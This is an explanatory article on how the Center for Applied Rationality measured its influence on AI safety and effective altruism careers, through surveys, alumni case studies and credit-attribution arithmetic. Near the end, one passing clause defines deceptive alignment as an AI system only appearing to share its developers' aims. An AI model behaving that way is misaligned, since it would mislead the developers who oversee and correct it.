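# How the Center for Applied Rationality tried to measure its effect on AI safety careers

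## CFAR's turn to AI risk and its first measurements, up to 2016

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches techniques for forming accurate beliefs and acting on them effectively. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry. Its standard course, the mainline workshop, is residential and lasts about four days. In 2016 CFAR made reducing the risk from advanced artificial intelligence its main aim. It then had to show that a few days of reasoning exercises could change what people did for AI safety, the effort to keep powerful AI systems from causing catastrophic harm.

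CFAR workshops teach techniques such as goal factoring and double crux. In goal factoring, a participant takes a current or planned activity, such as a degree, lists the separate goals it serves, and looks for a better way to reach each one. In double crux, two people who disagree look for a question on which both their opinions depend, so that answering it would change at least one person's mind. Salamon (2016), in *Why CFAR's Mission?*, gave practice topics ranging from the world's oil sales in 1970 to the most effective charities. She wrote that CFAR had tried classes of an hour, three hours and a day, but that participants at the longer residential events gave higher scores for how glad they were to have come. Over several days, they also relaxed enough to question whether they wanted to stay in careers where they felt stuck.

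CFAR developed alongside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. In 2015 CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which helped MIRI find new researchers. CFAR also had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money or working hours will do the most good. Many of them rank AI among the most serious threats to humanity.

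### From general rationality to AI risk

CFAR's early goals extended beyond AI risk. *Why CFAR?*, a fundraising post from December 2013, described CFAR's long-term goal as creating people who would solve important problems, "whatever the important problems turn out to be". CFAR wanted these people to be competent, to hold accurate beliefs even where data is scarce, and to care about improving the world.

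By January 2016 Salamon had a narrower audience in mind. She prioritised people by how much they would help the world if they thought well, multiplied by how easily CFAR could help them think well. Science and mathematics students scored well on both, while politicians were harder to reach. When a reader asked what real problems CFAR's students had solved through better thinking, Salamon pointed to alumni (people who have attended a CFAR programme) who ran start-ups or did research at MIRI and elsewhere, but she knew of no notable discoveries yet.

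Salamon (2016) announced the change of mission on 3 December 2016 in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. Her premise, close to that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, was that inventing general AI would matter enormously. She argued that weaknesses in how people think together, which she called "collective epistemology", held back safety efforts more than a shortage of people who endorsed or acted on "AI safety". CFAR would therefore try to improve individual reasoning and the social habits that let groups reason, among the fairly small number of people already working on threats to humanity's survival. Her target groups were AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing a career, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to study how thinking works.

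The claim behind the new mission is that a workshop improves how someone thinks, that better thinking leads that person to choose more useful work or to do the same work sooner or better, and that this work lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. For example, a participant may think better and keep the same job, or take a safety job and produce nothing of use. Nobody can directly measure AI risk before and after a workshop, so career changes are the obvious thing to count.

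Salamon had just argued that the number of people was not the main bottleneck, so counting alumni who moved into AI safety fits her argument a little awkwardly. The count supports her theory only if those alumni moved because they had reasoned well, or if they reasoned better than their colleagues once they arrived.

Some of CFAR's supporters disliked the announcement. One alum had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was at least nominally separate from MIRI, though the two shared staff and office space. Another reader feared that openly declaring a cause would put more pressure on participants to accept the community's view of AI instead of thinking it through for themselves. CFAR answered a related worry by promising to continue the general workshops, partly because it valued an independent rationality community and partly because it still needed the revenue. Later that month, Salamon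 offered the phrase "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" in reply to a question from Zolayvar (2016) in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*. She added that she had not yet worked out how to express the idea clearly.

### What it takes to measure an effect

If thirty of a hundred participants take AI safety jobs within two years of a course, and twenty-five of them would have done so anyway, the course has produced five extra careers. This difference between what happened and what would have happened without CFAR is the course's counterfactual impact. Nobody can observe how many participants would have taken those jobs anyway, so every evaluation of CFAR has to estimate that number. CFAR's new focus on AI risk made the estimate harder, since people who already care about AI risk are the most likely to enter the field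 without help.

Dan Keys, a research associate at CFAR who posted as Dan from CFAR, analysed a 2013 survey of readers of LessWrong, the online forum at the centre of the rationality community. Workshop alumni reported more practical benefits than other readers, but Keys urged caution because the results were both correlational and self-reported. Alumni also scored higher on "growth mindset", the belief that one can change. This seems to be a selection effect, in which people who already held that belief were more likely to sign up. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys found that people about to attend a workshop already averaged 3.04 on the four-point scale, above the 2.86 average for alumni in the earlier survey.

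Survey answers also depend on who is asked and when. An AI researcher who explains in 2017 why she left a software job in 2014 is giving a retrospective self-report, her own later account of what changed and why. She may be right, but she has had three years to settle on an explanation, and she can't observe what would have happened if she had skipped the workshop. Asking her how satisfied she is today, and again in a year, avoids relying on her memory but still relies on her assessment of herself.

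Effect size puts different measures on one scale. CFAR's version was

d = (average after − average before) ÷ standard deviation before,

where the standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points and the average rises by 3, then d = 0.3. A person at the new average would stand at about the 62nd percentile of the old group.

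### The 2015 Longitudinal Study

About a week before each four-day workshop held between February 2014 and April 2015, CFAR asked everyone attending to complete a survey, and 196 people did. When CFAR surveyed them again, 135 (69%) responded, an average of 361 days after the first survey, with a range of 190 to 564 days. Participants were on average just under 27 years old.

The study had no control group. Keys decided against a randomised one because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. Without one, he could study a much larger sample.

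Thirteen of the 24 outcome measures improved by a statistically significant amount. Chance alone would produce about one significant change, whether an improvement or a decline.

| Measure | Effect size (d) | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | CFAR |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | CFAR |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | CFAR |
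| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | CFAR |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | CFAR |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Established scale |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Established scale |
| General life satisfaction | 0.17 | Widely used question |
| Belief in one's own ability to cope | 0.16 | Established scale |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Established scale |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) | CFAR |
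| Hours of productive work | −0.10 (not significant) | CFAR |

A later online discussion, *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, includes a figure of 0.17 for the fall in neuroticism (emotional stability scored in reverse), but Keys's own figure is 0.13.

The five largest effects all come from questions that CFAR wrote itself. An organisation will naturally write questions about the things it teaches, but the answers to such questions are easier to sway. Someone who has spent four days hearing that it is wise to plan for obstacles knows which answer is the good one. Planning for obstacles showed the biggest gain among the four questions about projects (d = 0.48), and it was also the one that the workshop covered most directly. Keys saw this problem and advised readers to put less stock in that result and in the one about emotions. The rise in conscientiousness is harder to explain this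 way because it was measured with a standard personality questionnaire.

Keys included four tests of thinking, with disappointing results. Three of them, on overconfidence, anchoring and framing, failed to detect the bias in CFAR's participants even before the workshop, so they could hardly have shown an improvement. The fourth was a logic puzzle in which Jack, who is married, looks at Anne, and Anne looks at George, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person was looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. Of those who saw the puzzle before the workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of those who saw it afterwards, a difference well within the range of chance. CFAR had given each question to half the participants before the workshop and the other half after it, so that practice would not affect the results, but this left too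 few answers to detect anything but a large change.

Keys also said that participants' "epistemics and their impact on the world" were not a focus of the study. Those two topics are the first and last steps of the argument Salamon made a year later. The study is evidence about personal effectiveness, so using it in the case for AI safety requires assumptions about what more effective people go on to do.

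### What a before-and-after design cannot rule out

Comparing the same people at two dates shows that they changed but can't by itself show why. Keys took this problem seriously and ran several checks, some better than others.

Keys's best work dealt with the 61 people who never returned the second survey. If the workshop had done little for them, the average among the rest would overstate its effect. If none of them had changed at all, the true effects would be 69% of the reported ones. Keys thought this assumption too pessimistic. For the last two workshops, he followed up with participants until 42 of 48 had answered, and the combined effect was 0.54 standard deviations, the same as in the full sample. Missing answers probably inflated the results only modestly.

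Keys was less able to rule out growth that would have happened anyway. He noted that conscientiousness rises by only about d = 0.03 a year among people in their twenties, far less than the 0.24 he found. He also reasoned that if participants were improving steadily for other reasons, those who took the second survey after fifteen months should have gained more than those who took it after six, and they had not. Both checks are evidence against slow, steady growth, but neither rules out a burst of change around the time of the workshop. Someone who has just decided to change their life may book a workshop, change jobs and start exercising in the same few months, and the new job and the exercise would then look like effects of the workshop. Satisfaction with romantic life also rose, mainly because the share of participants in a relationship went from 58% to 67%. CFAR may have helped, or the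 rise may only reflect that people in their twenties tend to find partners. With a comparison group of similar people who did not attend, Keys could have estimated how much of the rise to expect without a workshop.

The results could also reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of people measured at an unusual moment to drift back towards their normal state. If people book a workshop when they feel low, they will look better a year later even if the workshop has no effect. Keys asked his colleagues, without telling them why, whether participants tended to arrive at a high point or a low one. Five replied, with ratings from −4 to +3 on a scale of −10 to 10 and an average of 0.4. He took this as a sign that the problem was small, but it is weak evidence because only five people replied and they disagreed about the direction.

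CFAR had once used a design that deals with most of these problems. In 2012 it randomised admission to some of its first workshops, accepting 15 applicants and keeping 17 as controls, and surveyed both groups again about a year later. Because both groups had wanted to come, motivation and timing should balance out between them. Keys reported significant gains in emotional stability and in people's belief in their own ability to cope, but warned that a small sample with many outcomes tends to produce false positives and inflated effects. Income, happiness and exercise showed no visible improvement, but this is little evidence either way, because a simple comparison of two groups of about sixteen would detect an effect of d = 0.24 only around one time in ten. By the end of 2015 CFAR had not published the full results or repeated the experiment with its workshops.

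### Open Philanthropy's grant and its conditions

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close links to effective altruism, recommended $1,035,000 for CFAR over two years. $120,000 of this was for EuroSPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted school pupils. The remaining $915,000 was for workshops and for strengthening the organisation through better salaries, an operations hire and outsourced accounting.

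Open Philanthropy wrote that CFAR's management and operations fell below the standard it normally expected of grantees, and that it had seen only limited improvement in two years. It funded CFAR anyway because it shared CFAR's goals and believed CFAR had already drawn some talented people into work on AI risk. It also thought a lack of money had contributed to these problems, after a poor fundraiser in the winter of 2015 left CFAR with very small reserves.

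The evidence for that belief was a few stories. Conversations with CFAR and comments by the physicist Max Tegmark suggested that workshops had played a significant role in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other large risks. The Summer Fellows Program seemed to have found researchers for MIRI. The founder of Wave, which cuts the cost of sending money abroad, called CFAR influential in the company's success. Open Philanthropy treated these stories as plausible, which seems about right since they came largely from people close to CFAR.

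Even when there was good evidence that CFAR had recruited someone, the value of that person's work was uncertain. When Open Philanthropy decided on the grant, it guessed that extra researchers at MIRI might be quite valuable. By the time it published its reasons, it had completed an evaluation of MIRI and substantially lowered its estimate. It also worried that CFAR might attract mainly people without a background in AI or machine learning, and it was highly uncertain how much such people could contribute.

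So the funder asked for better evidence, and its decision on renewal would depend partly on whether CFAR published measures of its impact, "especially on significant plan changes by CFAR alumni". Its follow-up questions included how many such changes there had been, which mattered most, and whether groups working on AI risk had found staff or donors through CFAR.

CFAR set its own deadlines in *Metrics and Milestones*. It undertook to have clear metrics in use within six months of the grant and to publish them within twelve, along with an explicit model of its mission and concrete targets. The metrics would cover participants' satisfaction and personal effectiveness, their attempts to do good, CFAR's reputation among alumni and donors, and the staff hours each workshop took. The milestones also included financial reports and staff management. CFAR aimed to hit all of them and expected to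 hit 80%. Without the grant, it expected to hit about 15%, because senior staff would be busy selling workshop places.

CFAR proposed to track changes of plan that participants reported making after a workshop, while Open Philanthropy wanted to know about changes "attributable to CFAR". CFAR could collect reported changes with a questionnaire, but attributing them to CFAR also required judging what each person would have done without the workshop, and the milestones gave no method for doing that.

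## The case studies of January 2017

A month after Salamon announced the new mission, CFAR (2017) published case studies of alumni whose work related to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Most of these alumni worked on AI safety. The case studies cover three organisations (MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and a start-up called Arbital) and thirteen people, nine of them at MIRI or Arbital. CFAR described how it and the community around it had influenced each person, and compared this with guesses about what would have happened if they had never become involved.

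The case studies dealt with careers and research, whereas the 2015 study had recorded how people rated their own lives. CFAR judged what someone would have done without the workshop mostly by asking them.

### Turning guesses into credit

Patrick LaVictoire, a research fellow at MIRI, gave the clearest answer. When he attended a workshop in 2012, he was deciding between an academic career and a job as a data scientist. Goal factoring and another technique helped him decide to leave academia for Silicon Valley. The workshop also brought him closer to people around MIRI, and he later attended MIRI's own workshops, co-wrote a paper and joined the staff in 2015. He thought CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, though he didn't expect to be especially well calibrated on such questions.

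Imagine a hundred people in LaVictoire's position in 2012. If CFAR exists, 60 of them end up at MIRI, and if it doesn't, 30 do. CFAR's share of the credit for each one who joined is therefore

(60 − 30) ÷ 60 = 0.5,

or half. The divisor is 60 because LaVictoire did join, so the 40 who went elsewhere no longer matter. The answer depends heavily on the lower figure, which nobody can check. If he had said 45%, CFAR's share would be a quarter, and if he had said 15%, it would be three quarters.

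CFAR's effect on Scott Garrabrant has to be calculated differently, because he thought he would probably have joined MIRI anyway. In 2015 he was a mathematics student at UCLA with a year of his PhD left. He had already made progress on some of MIRI's research problems and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. After the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, he committed to MIRI, finished his PhD in five months and started that December. He guessed that without CFAR he would most likely have joined half a year later, but might have taken the postdoc instead.

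Garrabrant stayed at MIRI until the end of June 2024, or about 102 months. If CFAR did no more than bring his start forward, it added six of those months, about 6% of the total. The postdoc changes this a good deal. Garrabrant didn't say how likely it was, so suppose the chance was 20% and that it would have kept him away from MIRI for good. The expected gain is then

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 102 = 25.2 months,

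about a quarter of his time there. If the postdoc would only have delayed him by three years, the gain falls to 12 months. Either way, most of CFAR's credit comes from the less likely possibility, which is also the one he said least about.

Some months were more useful than others, which a count of months doesn't capture. Garrabrant was mainly responsible for logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, considered it MIRI's most important result in five years. Without CFAR, the paper might have appeared in 2017 instead of 2016, and how much that delay would have mattered depends on whether anyone needed the result in the meantime.

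Before her workshop in January 2015, Jessica Taylor planned to do machine learning research at Google. She spent much of the workshop thinking about her career, and that August she joined MIRI, where she came to lead one of its two research programmes. She put the chance that she would never have joined without the workshop at between 10% and 50%. She also thought CFAR, including its alumni network, had made her 15 to 20% more productive.

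If any delay is ignored, Taylor's expected output without CFAR is the chance that she would have joined anyway multiplied by the share of her output that she would have managed without the productivity gain. At the low end of her estimates, this is 0.9 ÷ 1.15, or 78% of her actual output, so CFAR's share is 22%. At the high end, CFAR's share is 58%. This range is wide, yet it still leaves out any value that the job at Google might have had for AI safety, though Taylor had hoped to have some influence there.

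CFAR's effect on the Future of Life Institute is even harder to assess, because so many people were involved. The institute began in March 2014, and in January 2015 it brought leading AI researchers and safety researchers together in Puerto Rico. The conference led to a $10 million research grant from Elon Musk. Four of the institute's five founders were CFAR alumni. CFAR traced the origins back to 2011, when Victoria Krakovna attended a forerunner of CFAR's workshops and met some rationalists from Boston, where she was about to start a PhD. In 2013 she and several of them set up a group house called Citadel. That autumn she met two of her future co-founders, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, when they visited. Citadel later became a hub for the volunteers who did much of the work of launching the institute.

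Credit shrinks with each link in a chain like this. To use invented numbers, if CFAR deserves half the credit for Citadel, Citadel half for the volunteers, and the volunteers half for the institute, then CFAR's share by this route is one eighth. There was also a second route, since Tegmark, Tallinn and Meia Chita-Tegmark had all attended a CFAR workshop in March 2013. Tegmark called CFAR "instrumental" in the institute's birth. But he and Tallinn had already worked on a conference in 2011 with the fifth founder, Anthony Aguirre. Krakovna doubted that the institute would have taken the same form without the rationality community, but she thought some of the founders would most likely have started a similar project.

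### Soares's estimate for MIRI

Soares estimated that the personal effectiveness MIRI's staff had gained through CFAR accounted for 5 to 10% of MIRI's research output. His estimate excludes recruitment, so any credit for bringing in LaVictoire or Garrabrant would be additional.

The estimate rests on Soares's judgement, and the only example CFAR gave in support was that he thought double crux had helped researchers work together. CFAR reported no measure of output and no comparison with researchers who had never attended a workshop. Most of MIRI's staff had attended one, so there were few people to compare them with. Taylor's gain of 15 to 20% would mean that CFAR accounted for 13 to 17% of her output, so either she gained more than most of her colleagues or Soares was more sceptical than she was.

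Soares had a connection to CFAR, since he attributed his arrival at MIRI in 2014 to Benya Fallenstein, a researcher whom CFAR had helped MIRI hire. But he also knew the team's work better than almost anyone, and he would probably have given a figure higher than 5 to 10% if he had wanted to flatter CFAR.

His view of hiring matters more for calculating CFAR's effect. He thought MIRI had been so short of talent from 2013 to 2016 that if one of its researchers had not joined, the team would most likely have been smaller. In that case each recruit was a net addition to the team, whereas if MIRI could have hired someone else, CFAR should get credit only for the difference between the two candidates.

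### How far to trust the stories

CFAR picked people who were already doing the kind of work it hoped to encourage, and it invited other alumni to come forward for future case studies. This is a reasonable way to learn whether CFAR has ever changed a career, but it can't show how often, because thirteen good stories could come from a hundred participants or a thousand. CFAR's survey and interviews later in 2017 covered a broader group.

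CFAR also didn't look for people whom a workshop had drawn away from useful work, though some of the people it counted as successes gave up donations they would likely have made. Stephanie Zolayvar was a software engineer at Google who donated mainly to charities fighting global poverty. She thought that without CFAR she would probably still be doing something similar. Eric Rogstad guessed that he would have had an ordinary software job and given a tenth of his income to MIRI and charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Both joined Arbital instead. Finding CFAR's net effect would require subtracting those lost donations from the value of their work at Arbital, but CFAR estimated neither.

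The case studies also rely on memory. LaVictoire was recalling a decision more than four years old, and people tend to think well of a course that introduced them to their friends and colleagues. The subjects were speaking under their own names to an organisation they liked, and few people in that position would say that the course had made no difference.

Other groups could also claim credit for these careers. MIRI paid for the programme Garrabrant attended, and it had set the research problems that first interested him. MIRI and CFAR could each truthfully say that he might not have come without them, and a donor who added their claims together would count him twice. Stefan Schubert, a researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism, credited his move to both a CFAR workshop and the EA Global conference he attended soon afterwards. If he needed both, each organiser could claim full credit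 for it.

Separating CFAR's effect from that of the community around it is perhaps the hardest problem. Ben Hoffman, who wrote about effective altruism and existential risk, used the term "CFARbundle" for the two together. He held CFAR directly responsible for about 20% of the changes in his thinking that led to his work, and the wider community for another 40%, some of which was also due to CFAR. CFAR's share could therefore be anywhere from 20% to nearly 60%. Unlike LaVictoire's percentages, Hoffman's divide up a change in how he thought, and they can't be converted into a chance that he would have had a different career. Without a fifth of that change, he might have done exactly the same work or gone into finance.

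Even so, the case studies are better evidence than a list of grateful quotations. They name people and describe events that others could confirm or dispute, such as Garrabrant's rushed PhD. The best also explain how CFAR's teaching made a difference. MIRI had discussed hiring Fallenstein full-time in 2013, but she was very reluctant and couldn't say why. Shortly after a workshop, she talked it through with a CFAR staff member, partly using goal factoring, and worked out what felt so bad about leaving her PhD programme. The problems were fixable, and she took the job. General enthusiasm for AI safety doesn't easily explain her decision, because she already had it.

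Many of the alumni were frank about what would have happened without CFAR, and CFAR included their remarks even though they could make its effect look smaller to donors. Alexei Andreev, who co-founded Arbital, thought each step in his career could have happened without CFAR, though perhaps later. Schubert thought he might have followed much the same path one or two years behind.

A LessWrong user called Unnamed announced the collection in *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (2017). The only commenter reported "updating very slightly towards considering CFAR to have a large impact", which seems about right. The stories make it likely that CFAR changed at least a few careers, but the size of its total effect remains very uncertain.

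### What became of the people and organisations

Most of the value of the career changes that CFAR counted in January 2017 lay in work that people had yet to do. Counting them therefore meant making forecasts, some of which soon proved wrong.

Arbital was a website for explaining and debating complex subjects, based on an idea from MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. All four members of its team were CFAR alumni, and CFAR thought it might have a substantial effect on humanity's chances. A year later the company was closing. Andreev (2018), in *Arbital postmortem*, recalled that many people wanted to read clear explanations of mathematics but almost nobody wanted to write them. At its peak the site had about a dozen regular contributors. Rogstad and Zolayvar left in 2017 after disagreeing with Andreev about what to build next. Many readers liked Yudkowsky's guide to Bayes' rule, though Andreev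 couldn't tell whether they liked the platform or just Yudkowsky's writing.

Arbital's team realised around August 2016 that things were going badly, about five months before CFAR published its case studies. The case studies don't mention any trouble, so counting Arbital as an achievement was generous even then. In hindsight, losing the donations that Zolayvar and Rogstad would otherwise have made looks like a serious cost.

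LaVictoire and Taylor had both left MIRI by the time of its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), while Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in the case studies, had joined full-time. LaVictoire's departure changes how his case compares with Garrabrant's. If LaVictoire had stayed for ten years, CFAR's half share would have been five years of research, ten times the six months by which it probably brought Garrabrant forward. He stayed for roughly two, so the half share is about one year.

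People who leave MIRI can still do useful work. In 2018 Andreev singled out Taylor for mediating a discussion between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and writing it up, something he thought people in the community rarely did. In 2021 she published a critical account of her time around MIRI and CFAR.

MIRI later lost confidence in the kind of research it had hired these people to do. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, and quoted Soares's earlier verdict that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That push came after the case studies, so the verdict does not apply to logical induction. But Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, wrote that MIRI had also become "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone would solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) in time.

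That June the Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant and studied the theory of reasoning and agency, left MIRI to continue independently. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results soon enough. By late 2025 MIRI supported only a little in-house alignment research (MIRI 2025). MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) described the organization's work as informing policymakers and the public about the need for a global halt to frontier AI development.

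Anyone who shares MIRI's later view should value the researchers it hired in 2015 less than CFAR did in 2017, but others would disagree. One MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion during the 2025 fundraiser, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. Garrabrant also continued his research, and in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) he developed a mathematical way to infer the order of events from data. In December 2024, after Garrabrant had left MIRI, he, Mayer and colleagues published *Factored space models*, which presents a successor framework that he conceived and extends the approach to causes at different levels of abstraction.

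Among the case studies, the Future of Life Institute and Krakovna have lasted best. In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute was publicising a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Krakovna works on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) called the team the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. In *Victoria Krakovna*, her profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, she lists her current subjects as AI control and deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims.

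Krakovna's career may now be the most valuable outcome in the collection, but it is also one of the hardest to attribute to CFAR. In 2017 she said that she would have been less likely to get deeply involved with the Boston rationalists without CFAR, and less likely to work on AI safety without the Boston rationalists. She did not estimate how much less likely in either case. If CFAR deserves a tenth of the credit for a decade of her work, its share is one year, the same as its half share of LaVictoire's time at MIRI.

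## The 2017 alumni survey and interviews

The case studies could show that CFAR had changed some careers, but not how many. To find out, CFAR surveyed all its alumni in May 2016, about half a year before it announced its focus on AI risk. It surveyed them again in June 2017, with more room for written answers. Keys led the analysis. CFAR published the results in December 2017, along with findings from interviews with a smaller group.

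In the survey, CFAR asked alumni whether it had led them to do more good in the world. It asked those who said yes to describe what they had changed and what part CFAR had played. Staff read each person's answers and judged whether the person's current path was high-impact, whether it was substantially better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Anyone who met all three criteria counted as having an "increase in expected impact" (IEI).

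CFAR used the third criterion to address the question of attribution, which its 2016 milestones had left open. In practice, the criterion relied on a staff member's opinion of an alum's own explanation.

Because the impact was "expected", a student who had taken concrete steps towards a useful career could count before achieving anything. Donors generally had to have given effective charities at least $5,000 more than they would have on their old path, and at least $5,000 more than they would have without CFAR. A plan to give 5% of income could also qualify.

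### Who the 159 were

CFAR had 894 alumni in June 2017 and counted 159 of them, or 18%, as having an IEI. Staff sorted these people by their main type of work.

| Main type of work | People |
|---|---|
| Donations to effective altruism organisations or causes | 32 |
| On a path to technical AI safety, with no job in the field or relevant record yet | 28 |
| Other effective altruism careers | 27 |
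| Effective altruism or AI organisations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading or helping to run local groups and events | 17 |
| Working at or with MIRI | 15 |
| Working with CFAR or the summer programmes SPARC and ESPR | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

Most of these 159 people did not have AI safety careers. The 28 on a technical path were still preparing for one. The 15 counted under MIRI included people who had only collaborated with it, and the 19 at other organisations could have worked at DeepMind or OpenAI, but also at GiveWell, which mostly recommends charities that fight global poverty. Even if all 34 people in the last two groups worked on AI safety, they would make up about a fifth of the total. A few people in other categories may also have worked on AI safety, since someone in AI policy could be counted in the category for other effective altruism careers.

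The 13 people who worked with CFAR or the summer programmes included participants whom CFAR later hired. This raises a different problem, because hiring someone to teach workshops reduces AI risk only if the workshops do, and CFAR was trying to find out whether they did.

The 18% is a share of all alumni, but roughly half of them never answered the survey. CFAR counted those people as unaffected, except for a few it added after talking to them. Among those who did answer, the share was a little over a third. The true figure probably lies between the two, since people whose lives CFAR had changed were presumably more eager to reply. About a quarter of respondents gave too little detail for staff to judge, and CFAR counted them as having no IEI. CFAR was therefore cautious about missing answers, but it had less protection against cases where an alum gave it too much credit and staff agreed.

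### Were the AI-focused programmes three times as good?

Counting people gives a $5,000 donation the same weight as a new research career, so CFAR also rated the size of each person's change on a scale from 0.1 to 10. It called the result weighted IEI. People at MIRI and the other effective altruism and AI organisations had the highest average ratings, and donors and the "other" group had the lowest.

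CFAR found these ratings only a little helpful. It thought that people's impact varied by a factor of more than a hundred, and that it could not easily tell whether someone at the top deserved a 10, an 80 or a 200. If ten alumni were each rated 1, for example, an eleventh would account for half the total with a rating of 10 and 95% with a rating of 200.

CFAR took its scale from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which soon extended it, adding ratings of 100 and 1,000 in its *Annual review December 2017* (2017). The charity had recorded more than 3,200 changes of plan and estimated their total value at about $56 million. One person accounted for $20 million of that, with an estimated range of $700,000 to $60 million.

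The same review shows how much an organisation's impact depends on whether it causes a career change or only brings it forward. If 80,000 Hours had caused its hundred biggest changes outright, and each lasted thirty years, it would have added 3,000 years of work, compared with 200 if it had brought each one forward by two years. CFAR's three criteria don't distinguish between these cases, so LaVictoire's move to MIRI and Garrabrant's earlier start there could each count as an IEI.

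CFAR estimated that AI-focused programmes, such as the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, led to about 3.3 times as much weighted IEI per participant as mainline workshops. This is the average of two estimates, because many alumni had attended several programmes and CFAR couldn't tell which one deserved the credit. CFAR first gave every programme full credit for everyone who attended, which produced a ratio of 3.7. For example, someone with a rating of 10 who went to one mainline workshop and two AI-focused programmes added 10 to the mainline total and 20 to the AI-focused total. It then gave all the credit to the first programme each person attended, which produced a ratio of 2.9.

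Neither method accounts for differences between the people who attended the two kinds of programme. Among participants already involved in effective altruism or the rationality community, 32% had an IEI, compared with 14% of the rest. If everyone at the AI-focused programmes and half of those at mainline workshops were already involved, and the type of programme made no difference, 32% of the AI-focused group and 23% of the mainline group would have an IEI, a ratio of 1.4. If the changes in the AI-focused group were also 2.4 times as large on average, which is plausible for people heading to places like MIRI, the weighted ratio would be 3.3.

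These shares are invented, and the gap between 32% and 14% could partly reflect a real advantage of AI-focused programmes, even if people who were already involved attended more of them. But the example shows that selection alone could produce the whole gap. A fairer test would compare people with the same prior interest who went to different programmes, and CFAR reported no such comparison.

CFAR warned that the things that predicted an IEI did not necessarily cause it, yet it used the 3.3 to plan its next year. In its winter fundraiser, CFAR (2017) proposed that special programmes, mostly on AI or for alumni, should make up 89% of its schedule instead of 20%. Taking a mainline workshop as 1, the average programme would go from

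0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.3 = 1.46

to about 3, or 2.07 times as much. CFAR also hoped for a third more participants, and 2.07 × 1.33 gives 2.75. It called this a 275% increase, but 2.75 times as much is an increase of 175%. With a ratio of 1.4 instead of 3.3, the same plan would give an increase of about 67%, most of it from the extra participants.

CFAR's fundraising depended on this figure. Its special programmes were usually free to attend, and it expected its ideal schedule to lose $340,000, which it asked donors to cover. CFAR considered 3.3 conservative because the scale capped the largest changes at 10. It also suggested that sceptics multiply its forecast by 0.8, in case it ran short of good candidates. It did not allow for the possibility that these candidates would have done much the same work anyway.

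### The interviews

In July 2017, CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for 20-minute interviews. It focused on people whose work was relevant to existential risk and whom it had plausibly helped, and left out those whose impact came mainly from working at CFAR. Two didn't reply or didn't want a profile. CFAR dropped another five because it seemed to have made little difference to their paths, which left 22. CFAR wrote a profile of about two pages on each person and sent it to them to check.

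CFAR chose the 29 people partly because it thought it had influenced them, but a closer look showed otherwise for five of the 27 it could assess. If the same proportion applied to the 159 in the survey, the count would fall to about 130. This is only a rough estimate, because the 29 were an unusual group and CFAR didn't report how many of the five it had counted as having an IEI.

Twelve of the 22 worked on AI safety, nine of them in technical roles. CFAR included the other ten for their work on the effective altruism community, for example at 80,000 Hours or on a new version of LessWrong. It chose 12 of the 22 mainly for what it expected them to do in future.

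All 12 people working directly on AI safety had known about the problem before they came to CFAR, and for eight of them it was already a major focus. Some had already done research with MIRI. So even among its best cases, CFAR was not turning people new to the subject into safety researchers. It could still have helped people who knew about AI risk to act on it, as LaVictoire thought it had helped him, but the eight who were focused on it beforehand were the most likely to have entered the field without help. Whether or not CFAR improved people's abilities, it was good at spotting talent, since it had recognised most of the 22 as especially promising when they first arrived.

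CFAR judged that 13 of the 22 had an increase in expected impact worth at least as much as a new hire at an effective altruism organisation. Its approach resembled that of 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), which surveyed 38 people, most of them from such organisations, including two from CFAR and two from MIRI. They were asked how much money an organisation would have needed to make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. The median answer was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. On those figures, 13 hires are worth between about $3 million and $13 million. 80,000 Hours warned that many people had probably answered quickly and by instinct.

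CFAR's share of the credit for the 13 hires is also unclear. Staff estimated what percentage of the responsibility for each person's change was CFAR's, but did not publish the estimates. If CFAR deserved half the credit on average, its share would be equivalent to six or seven hires.

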